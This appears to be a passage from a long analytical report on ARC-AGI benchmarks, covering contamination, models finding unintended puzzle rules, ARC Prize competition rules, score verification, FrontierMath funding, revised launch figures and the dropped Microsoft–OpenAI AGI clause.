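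Training only on lookalike puzzles isn't enough. Mondorf and colleagues also tested two models trained from scratch on generated puzzles, which scored 17.6% and 7.4%. Qwen3.5-27B, a general language model, scored 63.5%. But lookalikes can help a model that already has some ability. A team from NVIDIA won the 2025 ARC Prize competition with 24% on hidden ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, using a small model, synthetic puzzles, and further training during the test.

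ARC Prize believes that leading models have had this kind of preparation for ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, whether or not their developers intended it. Its evidence comes from a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. Models receive the grids as digits from 0 to 9, and ARC assigns each digit a colour so that people can see the puzzles as pictures. The prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the colours, but Gemini's reasoning referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", which match ARC's colours. Even with a list of ARC's ten colours, a model guessing at random would have had only a 1 in 90 chance of getting both right.

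Gemini had almost certainly seen ARC material in training and recognised the format. Gemini could have learned the colours from the public puzzles and the programs people have written for them, so this doesn't show that Google trained it on millions of lookalike puzzles. It also doesn't show how much the familiarity raised Gemini's score.

A preliminary experiment gives a rough idea of how much familiarity can matter. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) replaced each digit with a symbol, such as an exclamation mark for 0, which leaves the puzzles themselves unchanged. Over two runs on public puzzles, GPT-5.2's average score fell from 79% to 65% on ARC-AGI-1 and from 23% to 15% on ARC-AGI-2.

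Beger and colleagues conclude that GPT-5.2 had become too used to the digits. It might just be worse at reading rows of punctuation, which the experiment did not test separately. It still solved about two thirds of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles in a notation it had probably never seen used for them, so most of its success didn't depend on the digits.

### Right answers from unintended rules

In the main part of the same study, a group that includes Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute tested whether models that give the right answer have found the rule the puzzle's designer intended. They used ConceptARC, a set of relatively easy puzzles about 16 concepts such as "inside and outside", with 480 test grids. They asked three models for both the finished grid and the rule in words, then classed each rule as intended, unintended but consistent with the examples, or wrong. The human answers came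 from an earlier study.

The table shows the results for models that received the puzzles as text and could run code:

| Solver | Correct grids | Correct grids with an unintended rule | Correct grids with a wrong rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (released version) | 75.6% | 20.9% | 6.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 9.5% | 9.1% |
| People | 73% | 3.2% | 4.1% |

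The last two columns are shares of the correct grids. About 27% of o3's correct grids came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with about 7% of people's.

In one puzzle, the solver has to find the colour in the middle. Claude's rule was to return the second smallest of the values that appear least often. This gave the right answer only because of which digits happened to stand for the colours. The rule would make no sense to someone looking at the picture, and it could easily fail on another example of the same puzzle.

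If we count only correct answers with an intended rule, o3 solved 55% of the puzzles. People solved between 54% and 68%, depending on how many of their unclear or missing rules were the intended ones. By this measure, o3 loses its small lead over people but doesn't fall far behind them.

The comparison has some weaknesses. People saw pictures while the models saw digits, and nobody has tested whether people would also use number tricks if given digits. Classifying the rules took judgement, although pairs of annotators agreed on 85% of a sample. A stated rule may also differ from how the model solved the puzzle, but the rule and the grid matched in more than 90% of the cases the researchers checked.

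Accuracy can also understate a model's ability. When o3 received the puzzles as images, it produced the correct grid for 29.2% of them but stated the intended rule for 40.0%. It often identified the rule but failed to produce the correct grid.

Three of the researchers later tested newer models in *PotARCin*. Besides solving each puzzle in the usual way, a model had to write a program for its rule, judge whether other examples followed the rule, invent a new example, repair a faulty one, and work backwards from a finished grid. The OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models solved 84–89% of the public ARC-AGI-1 training puzzles in the usual way. The five models in the study passed all five extra tests on 21–58% of those puzzles, and on 1–8% of 50 new handmade puzzles.

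These numbers are not as bad as they look. A solver with an independent 85% chance of passing each test would pass all five only 44% of the time. The new puzzles were also probably harder than ARC-AGI-1, and the study has no scores for ordinary people on the five tests. GPT-5.4's inconsistency on puzzles it had seemed to master is better evidence of shaky understanding. When given new versions of the tests for 20 puzzles on which it had passed everything, it passed all five only about 70% of the time.

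Mondorf and colleagues tested models' consistency by giving them ten test grids for each puzzle instead of the usual few. The best model got all ten right on fewer than 24% of the puzzles. A model with an independent 63.5% chance of solving each grid would get all ten right on only about 1% of puzzles, so the best model seems to apply some rules reliably and others unreliably.

The researchers also found that models' internal representations of the puzzles clustered more by operation, such as recolouring or moving an object, than by concept, such as inside and outside. This fits Pfister and Jud's description of the puzzles as combinations of a few operations, but the researchers studied models with published weights, not Astra.

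None of these studies used ARC-AGI-3, where a rule that works by accident is less likely to keep working, because a player has to apply what it has learned across at least six levels. In May, Opus 4.7 cleared one level with a false theory and got stuck on the next. Astra finished every level, usually in fewer moves than people, which would be very hard with rules that only happened to work.

### Can developers prepare a model for ARC-AGI-3?

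*ARC-AGI-3* describes two ways a developer can overfit a system to the benchmark. One is to prepare it for the particular public games, which is why ARC Prize ignores scores on them. The other is to prepare it for this kind of game in general, for example by training it on synthetic lookalikes. ARC Prize's main defence against the second is that the hidden games share few mechanics with the 25 public ones, so training on even thousands of variations of the public games would give a system only limited preparation for the hidden ones.

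But the paper also explains the design rules, so a developer could ask a model to write thousands of games that follow them, without starting from the public games. Checking solutions would be as easy as it is for grid puzzles, because a game registers a win automatically. The hidden games could be very different from the 25 public ones and still resemble some of the generated ones.

Making the games varied enough would be harder. ARC Prize's designers often found it more difficult to think of a new game than to program it, and a model that kept producing versions of the same few ideas would cover little of the hidden set. It is uncertain how well current models can invent varied games.

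ARC Prize says its official leaderboard will report on systems "that have not been specially prepared for ARC-AGI-3". It can't inspect a company's training data, so it sensibly promises to discount gains from targeting the benchmark only "to the extent possible".

### What the scores can't tell us about training

Whether developers trained the 2026 models on similar games is an open question. The indirect evidence points in different directions.

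In May, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 kept mistaking the games for familiar ones such as Breakout. Models with a lot of practice on unfamiliar abstract games would probably have done this less readily, so these two may not have had much. Astra, which arrived about four months later, scored eight times as high as GPT-5.6 Sol under the Standard harness but about the same overall on Artificial Analysis' index. We would expect this pattern if OpenAI had trained Astra on similar games, but also if Astra had become better at learning new things in general.

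The results of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Inkling 2 Small are easier to interpret. Both did very well on the grid puzzles and very badly in the games, which heavy training on grid puzzles would explain. This is only a guess about how their developers trained them, and the harness may also have affected the results.

A gap between public and hidden scores can reveal that a model has memorised public tasks. But training on a wide range of similar games would raise both scores, so a model could have practised on thousands of them and still show no gap.

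Training can also help without anyone targeting the benchmark. A company might train a model on many kinds of games and software to make it better at using computers, and the model might then do well on ARC-AGI-3. This would be closer to the general ability that ARC Prize wants to measure. Many of the human testers had presumably played video games before too, though not thousands of games built to the same specification.

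The public does not know whether OpenAI trained Astra on synthetic games, how many there were, or how closely they resembled the hidden ones. The same is true of the Google and Anthropic models that later scored above 96%. This matters under ARC Prize's definition of AGI, which depends on how much practice a system needs to learn a skill. The number of moves Astra made measures only its practice during the test. Without knowing how much practice it had before, nobody outside OpenAI can work out how efficiently it learned.

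## What do prize rules require, and what does winning or not winning show?

A team has to publish its code to win money in ARC Prize's annual competition, so outsiders can see how the winners built their programs. They can't see how OpenAI trained Astra. The competition runs on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning contests. In 2026, it has one track for the grid puzzles, one for the games, and one for papers. ARC Prize describes the first two in *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* and *ARC-AGI-3 Competition*.

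| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 puzzles | 2026 games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
| Needed for the grand prize | 85% | 85% | Best write-up, at any score | 100% |
| Tasks that decide the result | Fully private | Fully private | Fully private | Fully private |
| Computing limit | About half the 2025 limit | About $50 | Kaggle's hardware limits | Kaggle's hardware limits |
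| Internet access | No | No | No | No |
| Publishing the code | Required for a prize | Required before seeing the final score | Required before seeing the final score | Required before seeing the final score |
| Grand prize | $600,000 | $700,000 | $275,000 | $700,000 |
| Other prizes | $50,000 for scores, $75,000 for papers | $50,000 for scores, $75,000 for papers, $175,000 in reserve | $275,000 in progress prizes, $150,000 for reaching 85% | $75,000 for scores, $75,000 for milestones |

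### What each condition is for

The ban on internet access keeps the hidden tasks secret, since a program with a connection could send them to its authors or to a company's servers. ARC Prize considers secrecy essential because people who know the problem in advance may put their own intelligence into the solution. The ban also excludes models that run only on their makers' servers, including the best ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Entrants can still download open models and run them on Kaggle's machines.

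The computing limit is meant to reward efficiency. NVARC, the NVIDIA team that won in 2025, spent about $0.20 per puzzle. Poetiq, a company that builds software around other firms' models, raised the ARC-AGI-2 score of Google's Gemini 3 Pro from 31% to 54%, but the cost rose from $0.81 to $31 per puzzle, according to ARC Prize's technical report, *ARC Prize 2025*. At that price, the 120 private puzzles would cost about $3,700, while the contest budget is about $50.

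The limit only covers the run on Kaggle, though. Teams can spend as much as they like on training beforehand, and NVARC used synthetic puzzles heavily. So the limit discourages brute-force search during the test but not preparation for it, and preparation also matters under Chollet's definition of intelligence.

Under the ARC Prize rules for 2026, entrants must release their own code under a licence that lets anyone reuse it freely, and any code they borrow must be open source. Publishing the code lets other people rerun a winning program, look for tricks and build on it.

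People have built on the winners' code. NVARC started from the program that won in 2024. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (2026) combined NVARC's program with their own, which has no neural network and searches for short programs that explain the examples. Alone, their program scored 13.33% on the public puzzles for far less than a cent per puzzle. They report that the combination scored 31.53% on Kaggle's live leaderboard. This isn't directly comparable with NVARC's winning 24%, because the live leaderboard uses the semi-private puzzles.

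ARC Prize has used the semi-private set for live standings since 2025. It reports scores on the fully private puzzles only once, after the contest closes, so teams can't keep adjusting their programs to see which changes raise the final score.

ARC Prize awards all prizes at its own discretion and may give more or fewer of them in keeping with "the spirit of the prize", so a score that meets the threshold does not quite guarantee the money.

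### The team that kept its code

In 2024, a team called MindsAI had the highest score on the private puzzles, 55.5%, according to ARC Prize's paper *ARC-AGI-2*. MindsAI did not publish its code, so the first prize of $25,000 went to the ARChitects, a team that scored 53.5%. The next two teams on ARC Prize's list of winners scored 40%.

The prize thus went to the best program that other people could examine, rather than the best program overall. The two-point difference hardly mattered here, because it is only about two puzzles out of 100 and could easily be luck.

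The official winner's score can understate what entrants can do. The 2024 prize list, for example, omits MindsAI's result, which was two points higher than the winner's. A gap that small was harmless, but a team with a much better method would have had a much stronger reason to keep it secret.

ARC Prize tightened the rule the next year. The archived rules in *ARC Prize 2025* require teams to share their code before they learn their official score on the private set, so a team can no longer wait to see whether it has won before deciding whether to publish. The drawback is that a secret method may now have no official result, whereas in 2024 people still learned that someone had reached 55.5%. MindsAI competed again in 2025, this time with open code, and came third with 12.64%.

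### The grand prize that nobody won

The 2024 competition attracted 1,430 teams and 17,789 entries, and the best score on ARC-AGI-1 rose from 33% to 55.5%, according to ARC Prize (2024). Nobody reached 85%, so the $600,000 grand prize went unclaimed. In 2025, ARC Prize switched to the harder ARC-AGI-2 and raised the grand prize to $700,000. None of the 1,455 teams came close to winning it. NVARC won the $25,000 award for the top score with 24.03%, and the ARChitects came second with 16.53%.

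A program can clear an 85% threshold partly by luck. On 120 puzzles, the threshold is 102 correct. A program with an independent 80% chance of solving each puzzle will solve at least 102 about one time in ten. A program that just cleared the threshold might therefore miss it on a new set of puzzles. The 2025 scores were too low for this to matter, but it would matter if several teams reached about 80%.

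A low-scoring entry can also be more interesting than a high-scoring one. In 2025, the top paper award was $50,000, twice the award for the top score. It went to Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau for the Tiny Recursive Model, which repeatedly revises its answer to a puzzle. The model has 7 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), very few by current standards. It scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2.

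The third-placed paper described CompressARC, a program that starts from random values and trains only on the puzzle it is solving. It solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles with 76,000 parameters. Its designers built in some assumptions about grids, but its score can't come from training on similar puzzles. By Chollet's definition, this score could be better evidence of intelligence than a much higher one from a model that had an unknown amount of training on similar puzzles.

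### Solved by models that couldn't enter

In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol passed 90% on both sets of grid puzzles at very little cost, as Alberto noted in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*. Its 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 was well above the 85% needed for the 2025 grand prize. But to enter the competition, OpenAI would have had to publish the model and run it offline on Kaggle's hardware.

ARC-AGI-2 was close to solved, but no team had claimed the prize for solving it. GPT-5.6's score shows that a machine can solve the puzzles, while a claimed grand prize would have shown that there was a cheap program for solving them that anyone could inspect and run without a company's permission.

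A prize may go unclaimed because machines can't do the task, but it may also go unclaimed because capable systems couldn't enter or their owners preferred to keep them secret. For a company with a leading model, $700,000 is probably far too little to justify publishing it. MindsAI gave up a much smaller prize rather than publish work far less valuable than a leading model. Sceptics of AI progress could therefore misuse an unclaimed prize as evidence that machines can't do the task.

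The prize is still relevant even though a commercial model has already done better, because researchers could retrain an open program without puzzles similar to those on the test and see how much of its score came from preparation.

In 2024, ARC Prize expected any conceptual breakthrough on its open leaderboard, which had no computing limits, to "rapidly roll down" to the competition. The best scores on the two leaderboards stayed close during that year's contest, although programs on the open leaderboard could use large commercial models and about a thousand times as much computing. Then in December, OpenAI's o3 preview scored well above every contest entry.

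The breakthrough has been slow to reach the prize competition. GPT-5.6 passed 90% on ARC-AGI-2 about a year and a half after o3's result, while Case and Danger's open program was at 31.53%. Other 2026 entries may have done better. Still, a gap of about 60 points suggests that people can know a task is possible without knowing how to do it cheaply.

ARC Prize says in its 2025 technical report that reaching 85% accuracy on grid puzzles is now mainly an engineering problem, but doing it efficiently still needs new scientific ideas. If this is right, a win under the computing limit would be more scientifically interesting than another high score from a large commercial model. It would also be weaker evidence of how close the most capable systems are to AGI, since those systems are not in the competition.

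### What changed in 2026

ARC Prize kept the name "grand prize" for ARC-AGI-2 in 2026, but the $275,000 now goes to the team with the best write-up of its solution. Judges score each write-up from 0 to 5 on six criteria and average the scores. Teams don't need to reach a minimum score on the puzzles.

The criteria may resemble those for the 2025 paper awards, which also had six: accuracy, universality, progress, theory, completeness and novelty. In that case, accuracy, meaning the score on the puzzles, would count for a sixth of the total. A write-up with one point for accuracy and five for each other criterion would average 4.3, beating the 4.2 of a write-up with five for accuracy and four for each of the others.

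An earlier version of ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* instead gave the grand prize to the top score, with $425,000 for first place, because 2026 would be the benchmark's last year in an official Kaggle contest. Under both versions, someone wins even if every program does badly.

This is a reasonable way for a foundation that wants new ideas to spend its money, but it changes what a win means. Winning the ARC-AGI-2 grand prize in 2025 would have meant that an open program had reached 85%, while winning it in 2026 means that the judges preferred one write-up to the others. The old condition now applies to the $150,000 bonus prize, which ARC Prize intends to carry over to 2027 if nobody earns it.

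A team needs 100% to win the $700,000 ARC-AGI-3 grand prize, whereas a team in the puzzle competition could fail 18 of the 120 puzzles and still reach 85%. Even Astra's best run, at 99.95%, would not have won. GPT-6.2 scored 100.00% on the semi-private games in November, but like Astra it is a closed model, and the prize depends on the fully private games.

ARC-AGI-3 also has milestone prizes for teams that publish their work partway through the contest. The first milestone closed on 30 June and paid three teams $25,000, $10,000 and $2,500. ARC Prize's announcement describes their methods but doesn't give scores, so it shows which approaches did best but not how close they came to 100%.

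All three winners used small open models. Tufa Labs took first place with The Duck, whose predecessor had won the 2025 preview competition. The Duck uses Qwen 3.6, a model with 27 billion parameters. The model writes and runs Python code to analyze the game, makes a move, checks the result and repeats. When the conversation gets too long, the software drops the oldest messages.

The other two, Reki and a program called "forge" by Md Boktiar Mahbub Murad, use Google's Gemma-4-31B. They give the model pictures of the game and prompt it for its next moves in a fixed format. Both keep a running memory of the model's conclusions.

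Added tools and features seem to have helped these teams less than one might expect. Tufa Labs reported that hand-made tools made its model worse, and credited its gains to better models and the use of images. Forge can generate several candidate moves and choose between them, but its best run had all such features switched off. These are the teams' own reports about small models, not controlled experiments, but they suggest that a prize with hidden games and open code doesn't simply reward whoever writes the most elaborate software. Murad also found that results on the public games predicted leaderboard results poorly, which supports ARC Prize's decision to ignore public scores.

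The second milestone closed on 30 September and the competition on 2 November. ARC Prize scheduled the final results for 4 December 2026. It had announced the previous year's winners on 5 December 2025.

### Older prizes for machine intelligence

Three older prizes show how much the meaning of a win depends on the rules.

| Prize | Condition for the top award | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Fredkin Prize, from 1980 | Beat the reigning world chess champion | Deep Blue's creators won $100,000 in 1997 |
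| Loebner Prize, from 1991 | Convince judges that a program is human, including with sound and images | Nobody won the gold medal |
| Winograd Schema Challenge, 2016 | Answer at least 90% of questions about ambiguous pronouns | The best entry scored 58%, and nobody won |

The computer scientist Edward Fredkin set up his prize in stages. Belle, a chess machine from Bell Labs, earned $5,000 in 1983 for reaching master level, and Deep Thought earned its creators $10,000 in 1989 for playing at grandmaster level. The last stage was to beat the world champion.

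These conditions left very little to argue about. Unlike the ARC Prize competition, the Fredkin Prize let a company enter a closed, expensive machine. The result established what the best machine could do, but it didn't give anyone else the means to do it. Chollet's complaint about chess also implies that an unambiguous win doesn't necessarily show general intelligence.

The businessman Hugh Loebner offered a prize for a version of the Turing test, in which judges hold conversations and try to tell the programs from the people. The silver medal was for a program that judges couldn't distinguish from a person in text, and the gold medal was for one that could also handle sound and images. No program won either medal, but the most convincing program each year won a bronze medal, even if it had convinced hardly any judges.

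Like the Loebner contest's bronze medal, the 2026 ARC-AGI-2 grand prize now goes to the best entry of the year, whether or not that entry is good. No one ever won the Loebner silver medal, but the contest held its last round in 2019, about six years before GPT-4.5 passed for human in a separate study. That study had different rules, so it doesn't show that GPT-4.5 would have won silver, but it does show that the lack of a silver medallist stopped being informative once the contest ended.

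The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge as a test that would be harder to pass by evasive chatting. A typical question gives the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big" and asks what "it" refers to. If "big" becomes "small", the answer changes from the trophy to the suitcase. Levesque hoped a program would need common sense to answer reliably.

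The software company Nuance offered $25,000 for a program that reached 90%. Only a few teams entered the 2016 contest, and none got past the opening round of related pronoun questions. The organisers cancelled the 2018 contest. By 2019, language models with extra training on similar questions had passed 90% on the public set.

Years before ARC-AGI-2, this benchmark was also solved without anyone claiming its prize. The models that could have won arrived after the sponsor had given up, whereas ARC-AGI-2's prize rules kept such models out. Both cases show why a prize's list of winners shouldn't be used as a record of what machines can do.

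### What a prize for AGI would need

None of these prizes could settle whether a system is AGI, and ARC Prize doesn't claim that its own could. ARC Prize says it is exploring how its next tests might assess open-ended innovation and self-improving AI systems. It has not proposed a prize for proving AGI, so most of the conditions below are inferred from the weaknesses of the existing prizes.

The organisers should write the tasks after the entrant has frozen the system. ARC Prize already requires that a solution's builders not know the tasks in advance, but its hidden tasks exist while entrants are still training. If, before the tasks were written, entrants had to deposit the finished model or publish a digital fingerprint that would reveal any later change, no leaked task could have helped in training.

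Developers could still train on similar tasks, because they would know what kind of task to expect. The organisers would also have to vary the format, for example by replacing grid games with a kind of task no previous round had used. That would be expensive, because every serious claim would require a new round of design and human testing like the one for ARC-AGI-3.

The tasks should also come from several unrelated fields, consistent with the broad suite that Morris and colleagues call for. Each field would need its own pass mark, because an average can hide a complete failure in one of them.

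Each claim of AGI should get one attempt, announced in advance. Teams averaged about ten entries in 2025, which is fine for a research contest but not for a claim of AGI. If a system that doesn't deserve to pass has a one in ten chance per attempt of passing by luck, ten attempts on fresh tasks give it about a 65% chance of passing at least once.

A fixed budget of $50 would make little sense for this purpose. ARC Prize's definition of AGI requires learning as efficiently as a person, so one possible limit is what people are paid to do the same tasks. Astra's best run would have exceeded that limit, because it cost far more per game than the basic fee ARC Prize paid its testers. Under a definition that ignores cost, such as Morris and colleagues', the organisers could report what each run cost without setting a limit.

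Finally, the prize would need a way for closed models to enter, since the strongest claims are likely to be about them. No commonly used definition of AGI requires the developer to publish the system. Publication could also be dangerous, because anyone with a copy of a model like Astra could try to remove its safeguards against cyberattacks.

Using new tasks for each attempt would make it easier to admit closed models. ARC Prize keeps its tasks away from company servers mainly because it needs to use them again. If the organisers retired every task after one attempt, a company could keep a copy without gaining an advantage in the next round. But someone at the company could still help the model during the test, so the organisers would have to watch the test or run it on a sealed machine that the company doesn't control.

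## Who checks a score, and who could check a claim of AGI?

ARC Prize tests commercial models by sending its hidden tasks to servers that the companies run, rather than using a sealed machine, and relies on agreements to keep the tasks secret. Despite this weakness, it is a more independent judge of a score than the company that built the model, and nobody does a comparable job for claims of AGI.

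### How ARC Prize verifies a score

Companies and start-ups often announced ARC scores at product launches or while raising money, but they used different tasks and prompts, so their figures were hard to compare. In November 2025, ARC Prize responded with a programme called ARC Prize Verified, under which a score counts as verified only if the model earned it on hidden tasks through ARC Prize's own process.

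According to ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy*, staff write a configuration file for each new model with its name, reasoning level and token limit. Their testing program, which anyone can download, then sends the semi-private tasks to the model through its maker's API. The model gets no extra tools unless the file enables them. Web search is not allowed because it could leak the tasks. ARC Prize runs each configuration once.

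It then publishes the score and the cost at retail prices, along with the model's answers to the public grid puzzles and replays of the games. It has to publish within 30 days of the model's release, or of finishing the test if the model is already out, and sponsors can't delay this. The published tables help people catch mistakes. For example, The Next Web pointed out that François Chollet gave Astra's score under the Standard harness as 66% in a post, but the table has 62.7%.

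Outsiders can rerun the program on public tasks, but they can't repeat the hidden test because they don't have its tasks. ARC Prize therefore recruited four academics to audit its process: Todd Gureckis, Guy Van den Broeck, Melanie Mitchell and Vishal Misra. It expected to add more, but the current policy lists only Gureckis, Mitchell and Misra. They review the method and advise on suspected cheating, but they don't review every result, so they might miss a mistake in a single run. Mitchell's membership is reassuring because her group reported that many of o3's correct answers came with unintended rules.

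The policy also limits the cost of each semi-private run to $10,000. All 12 of Astra's runs exceeded that limit, and together they cost about $358,500, according to ARC Prize's table. The policy now refers to the Astra results, so the foundation has revised it since then, but the limit is still there, perhaps because nobody thought to update a rule that suited the cheaper grid puzzles.

The exception matters because a model that gets more runs has more chances of a high score. Astra had six runs under each harness, at different reasoning settings, and the headline figures are the best of the six. ARC Prize tested Claude Opus 5 at only one setting. The number of settings makes little difference under the Provider Adapter harness, where all of Astra's scores were high. But under the Standard harness, Astra's scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%, so a model tested at one setting could look much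 weaker than it is. ARC Prize should say when it will exceed the limit, and for which models.

### Leaks and donations

Before testing a company's models, ARC Prize requires the company to agree not to retain any data from the test. The policy doesn't mention inspecting the company's servers, so this protection depends mostly on the company's honesty. ARC Prize acknowledges that some tasks may leak over time. As further defences, it releases a new benchmark about once a year and monitors the gap between public and semi-private scores.

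Monitoring the gap makes sense for ARC-AGI-1, where the public puzzles are easier. Models should do worse on the hidden puzzles, so a narrowing gap could mean that the hidden ones have leaked. But according to the same policy, the public ARC-AGI-3 games are harder than the semi-private ones. A leak would push the semi-private score further above the public score, so a widening gap would be the warning sign. Near 100%, the semi-private score can hardly rise further, so we can't learn much about Astra from the comparison.

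ARC Prize also takes donations from AI laboratories, which is a different kind of weakness. When it launched the Verified programme, it announced that five laboratories were sponsoring ARC-AGI-3 to pay for more and better games, the software to run them, and wider access for researchers. The foundation said that "donating to the nonprofit does not impact verification scoring for donors". Under its policy, sponsors can't see the hidden tasks or influence what the foundation tests, how it tests or when it publishes. The foundation discloses its donors. Staff and board members with a personal interest in a laboratory must stay out of decisions about testing that laboratory's models.

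The results so far are consistent with this reply. The laboratories helped pay for ARC-AGI-3, yet every model that ARC Prize tested at launch scored below 1%. A program counts the moves, which also leaves little room for favouritism in the scoring.

The foundation has more discretion over which models to test, how many settings to pay for, and which harness to use. It reported Astra's Provider Adapter results after OpenAI had argued publicly that the official harness limited its models' performance. There were good reasons to add this test condition, ARC Prize published both sets of scores, and there's no evidence that donations influenced the decision. But there would be no reason to ask whether they did if the foundation took no money from AI laboratories.

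### FrontierMath

The funding of FrontierMath, the mathematics benchmark on which OpenAI reports 97.6% for Astra, caused a more serious problem. The research organisation Epoch AI announced the benchmark in November 2024. The next month, OpenAI announced that o3 had scored about 25% on it, compared with about 2% for earlier models.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later explained that OpenAI had commissioned the benchmark's 300 core problems. OpenAI owned them and had access to the problems and solutions, except for 50 that Epoch AI was still finalising. For those 50, OpenAI would get the problems but not the solutions.

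OpenAI's arrangement with Epoch AI became public in stages. Under their contract, Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement. It asked before announcing the benchmark, but OpenAI agreed only ahead of the o3 announcement. Epoch AI then disclosed the partnership, but not who owned the problems or who could see the solutions. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about OpenAI's role. Most of them thought that only Epoch AI would use their work, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*.

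In a reply to the forum post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch AI said that OpenAI had agreed not to train on the problems, but only verbally. Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed that OpenAI had reported o3's score accurately. But he said that Epoch AI couldn't vouch for the score until it had tested the model on the 50 held-out problems, The Decoder reports.

There is no evidence that OpenAI broke the agreement, but a developer can benefit from having the solutions without training on them, for instance by testing several versions of a model and keeping the one that scores best. People who read about o3's score in December 2024 couldn't take this into account because they didn't know about OpenAI's access. ARC Prize's sponsors, by contrast, don't own its hidden tasks or have the solutions.

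### The changing figures in Astra's launch post

OpenAI supplied most of the figures in Astra's launch post, and some of them changed after publication. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the post for Fortune. These are some of the changes:

| Figure | First archived copy, 3 September | About three hours later | 4 September |
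|---|---|---|---|
| Astra's hallucination rate | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol's hallucination rate | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol on FrontierMath | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 on FrontierMath | 87.8% | 78% | 83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol on OpenAI's own version of ExploitBench | 5.5% | 11.5% | 11.5% |

OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points, depending on the exact version of the model, the software around it and the run. It said it had corrected the figures to give its best estimate of how the available models perform. It was also considering changing Sol's ExploitBench score back to 5.5%, because the higher score came from a reasoning level that customers can't buy. The company had withdrawn the post soon after first publishing it. It said it couldn't disclose the reasons, but that they had nothing to do with the figures.

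The changes don't look like a consistent attempt to make Astra look better. Several were reversed within a day, and doubling Sol's ExploitBench score made Astra's improvement look smaller. Two Anthropic models also gained between one and two points on a healthcare test. Random variation of a few points doesn't explain why Fable 5.1 lost nearly ten points, or why both hallucination rates returned to exactly their original values. OpenAI may have switched between two sets of results.

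Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at the company Snorkel AI, told Forlini that scores often change in the final hours before a launch. He would like companies to report what changed whenever they revise a score. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, were more suspicious and said companies can quickly rerun tests under different conditions to get better numbers for their marketing. They also complained that OpenAI's technical documentation for the hallucination test didn't give the number of questions.

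OpenAI changed its ARC-AGI-3 figure too. According to Forlini, a draft sent to reporters before the launch gave Astra's score as 98.6%, but by the next day the live post gave 99.99%. In ARC Prize's table, Astra scored 98.6% at maximum effort, and its best score was 99.9%, at high effort. So OpenAI probably replaced the result from the highest setting with the best result from any setting, which fits a note in its post that scores are "the maximum at any effort". The table doesn't include 99.99%, but readers can at least compare that figure with ARC Prize's results. They can't check the hallucination rate this way, because only OpenAI has the results.

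### The panel that would have verified AGI

For six months, OpenAI had an agreement under which outside experts would check whether it had built AGI. Its contracts with Microsoft, a major investor, had long depended on the term "AGI". In *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, Willison (2026) traces this to 2019, when OpenAI said it would license some "pre-AGI technologies" to fund its research.

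A contract needs a clearer test than the definition in OpenAI's charter. Willison cites a report in The Information that, under a 2023 agreement, OpenAI would have achieved AGI once its systems could generate about $100 billion in profits. A popular enough product with limited abilities might have met that test.

In October 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. The companies' revenue-sharing agreement would last until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end then or in 2030, whichever came first. Microsoft could use OpenAI's models and products until 2032, even if the panel verified AGI sooner.

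OpenAI therefore had a reason to declare AGI early, and Microsoft had a reason to dispute the claim. A neutral panel was a sensible solution, but Microsoft didn't say in its announcement who would choose the experts, what definition they would use or what evidence they would need. The panel would also have had no role unless OpenAI declared AGI.

This arrangement is no longer in place. On 27 February 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI said that their contract's definition of AGI and the process for determining whether OpenAI had achieved it were unchanged. Two months later, Microsoft (2026) announced an amended agreement under which OpenAI would keep making payments until 2030, with the total capped, "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress". The announcement doesn't mention AGI or the panel.

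Willison inferred from the new wording that the AGI clause no longer applied, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reports that the companies dropped it. Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026) adds that no independent panel remains and that OpenAI has no formal duty to announce AGI. According to techtrenches.dev's *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, confirmed in September that there was "no contractual AGI triggering anymore".

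Brockman made this remark at the Astra briefing, 129 days after the amendment. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes a report that he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" when asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring it. Under the October agreement, a formal declaration would have gone to the panel. By September, no one had to check his statement that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI.

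Under the amendment, OpenAI can no longer end its payments to Microsoft by claiming AGI. This removed one financial motive for making the claim, but OpenAI still has others. Siegler thinks AGI has become a marketing term, and Forlini notes that OpenAI may sell shares to the public in 2027.

According to the AGI Society, a group of researchers in the field, neither Brockman nor NVIDIA's Jensen Huang specified a definition, a test or a standard of evidence in his statement (*Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI*, 2026). The launch materials also left out GDPval, OpenAI's test of economically valuable tasks in 44 occupations. As techtrenches.dev points out, GDPval is the company's test that comes closest to the definition of AGI in its charter, although a high score wouldn't have proved AGI either.

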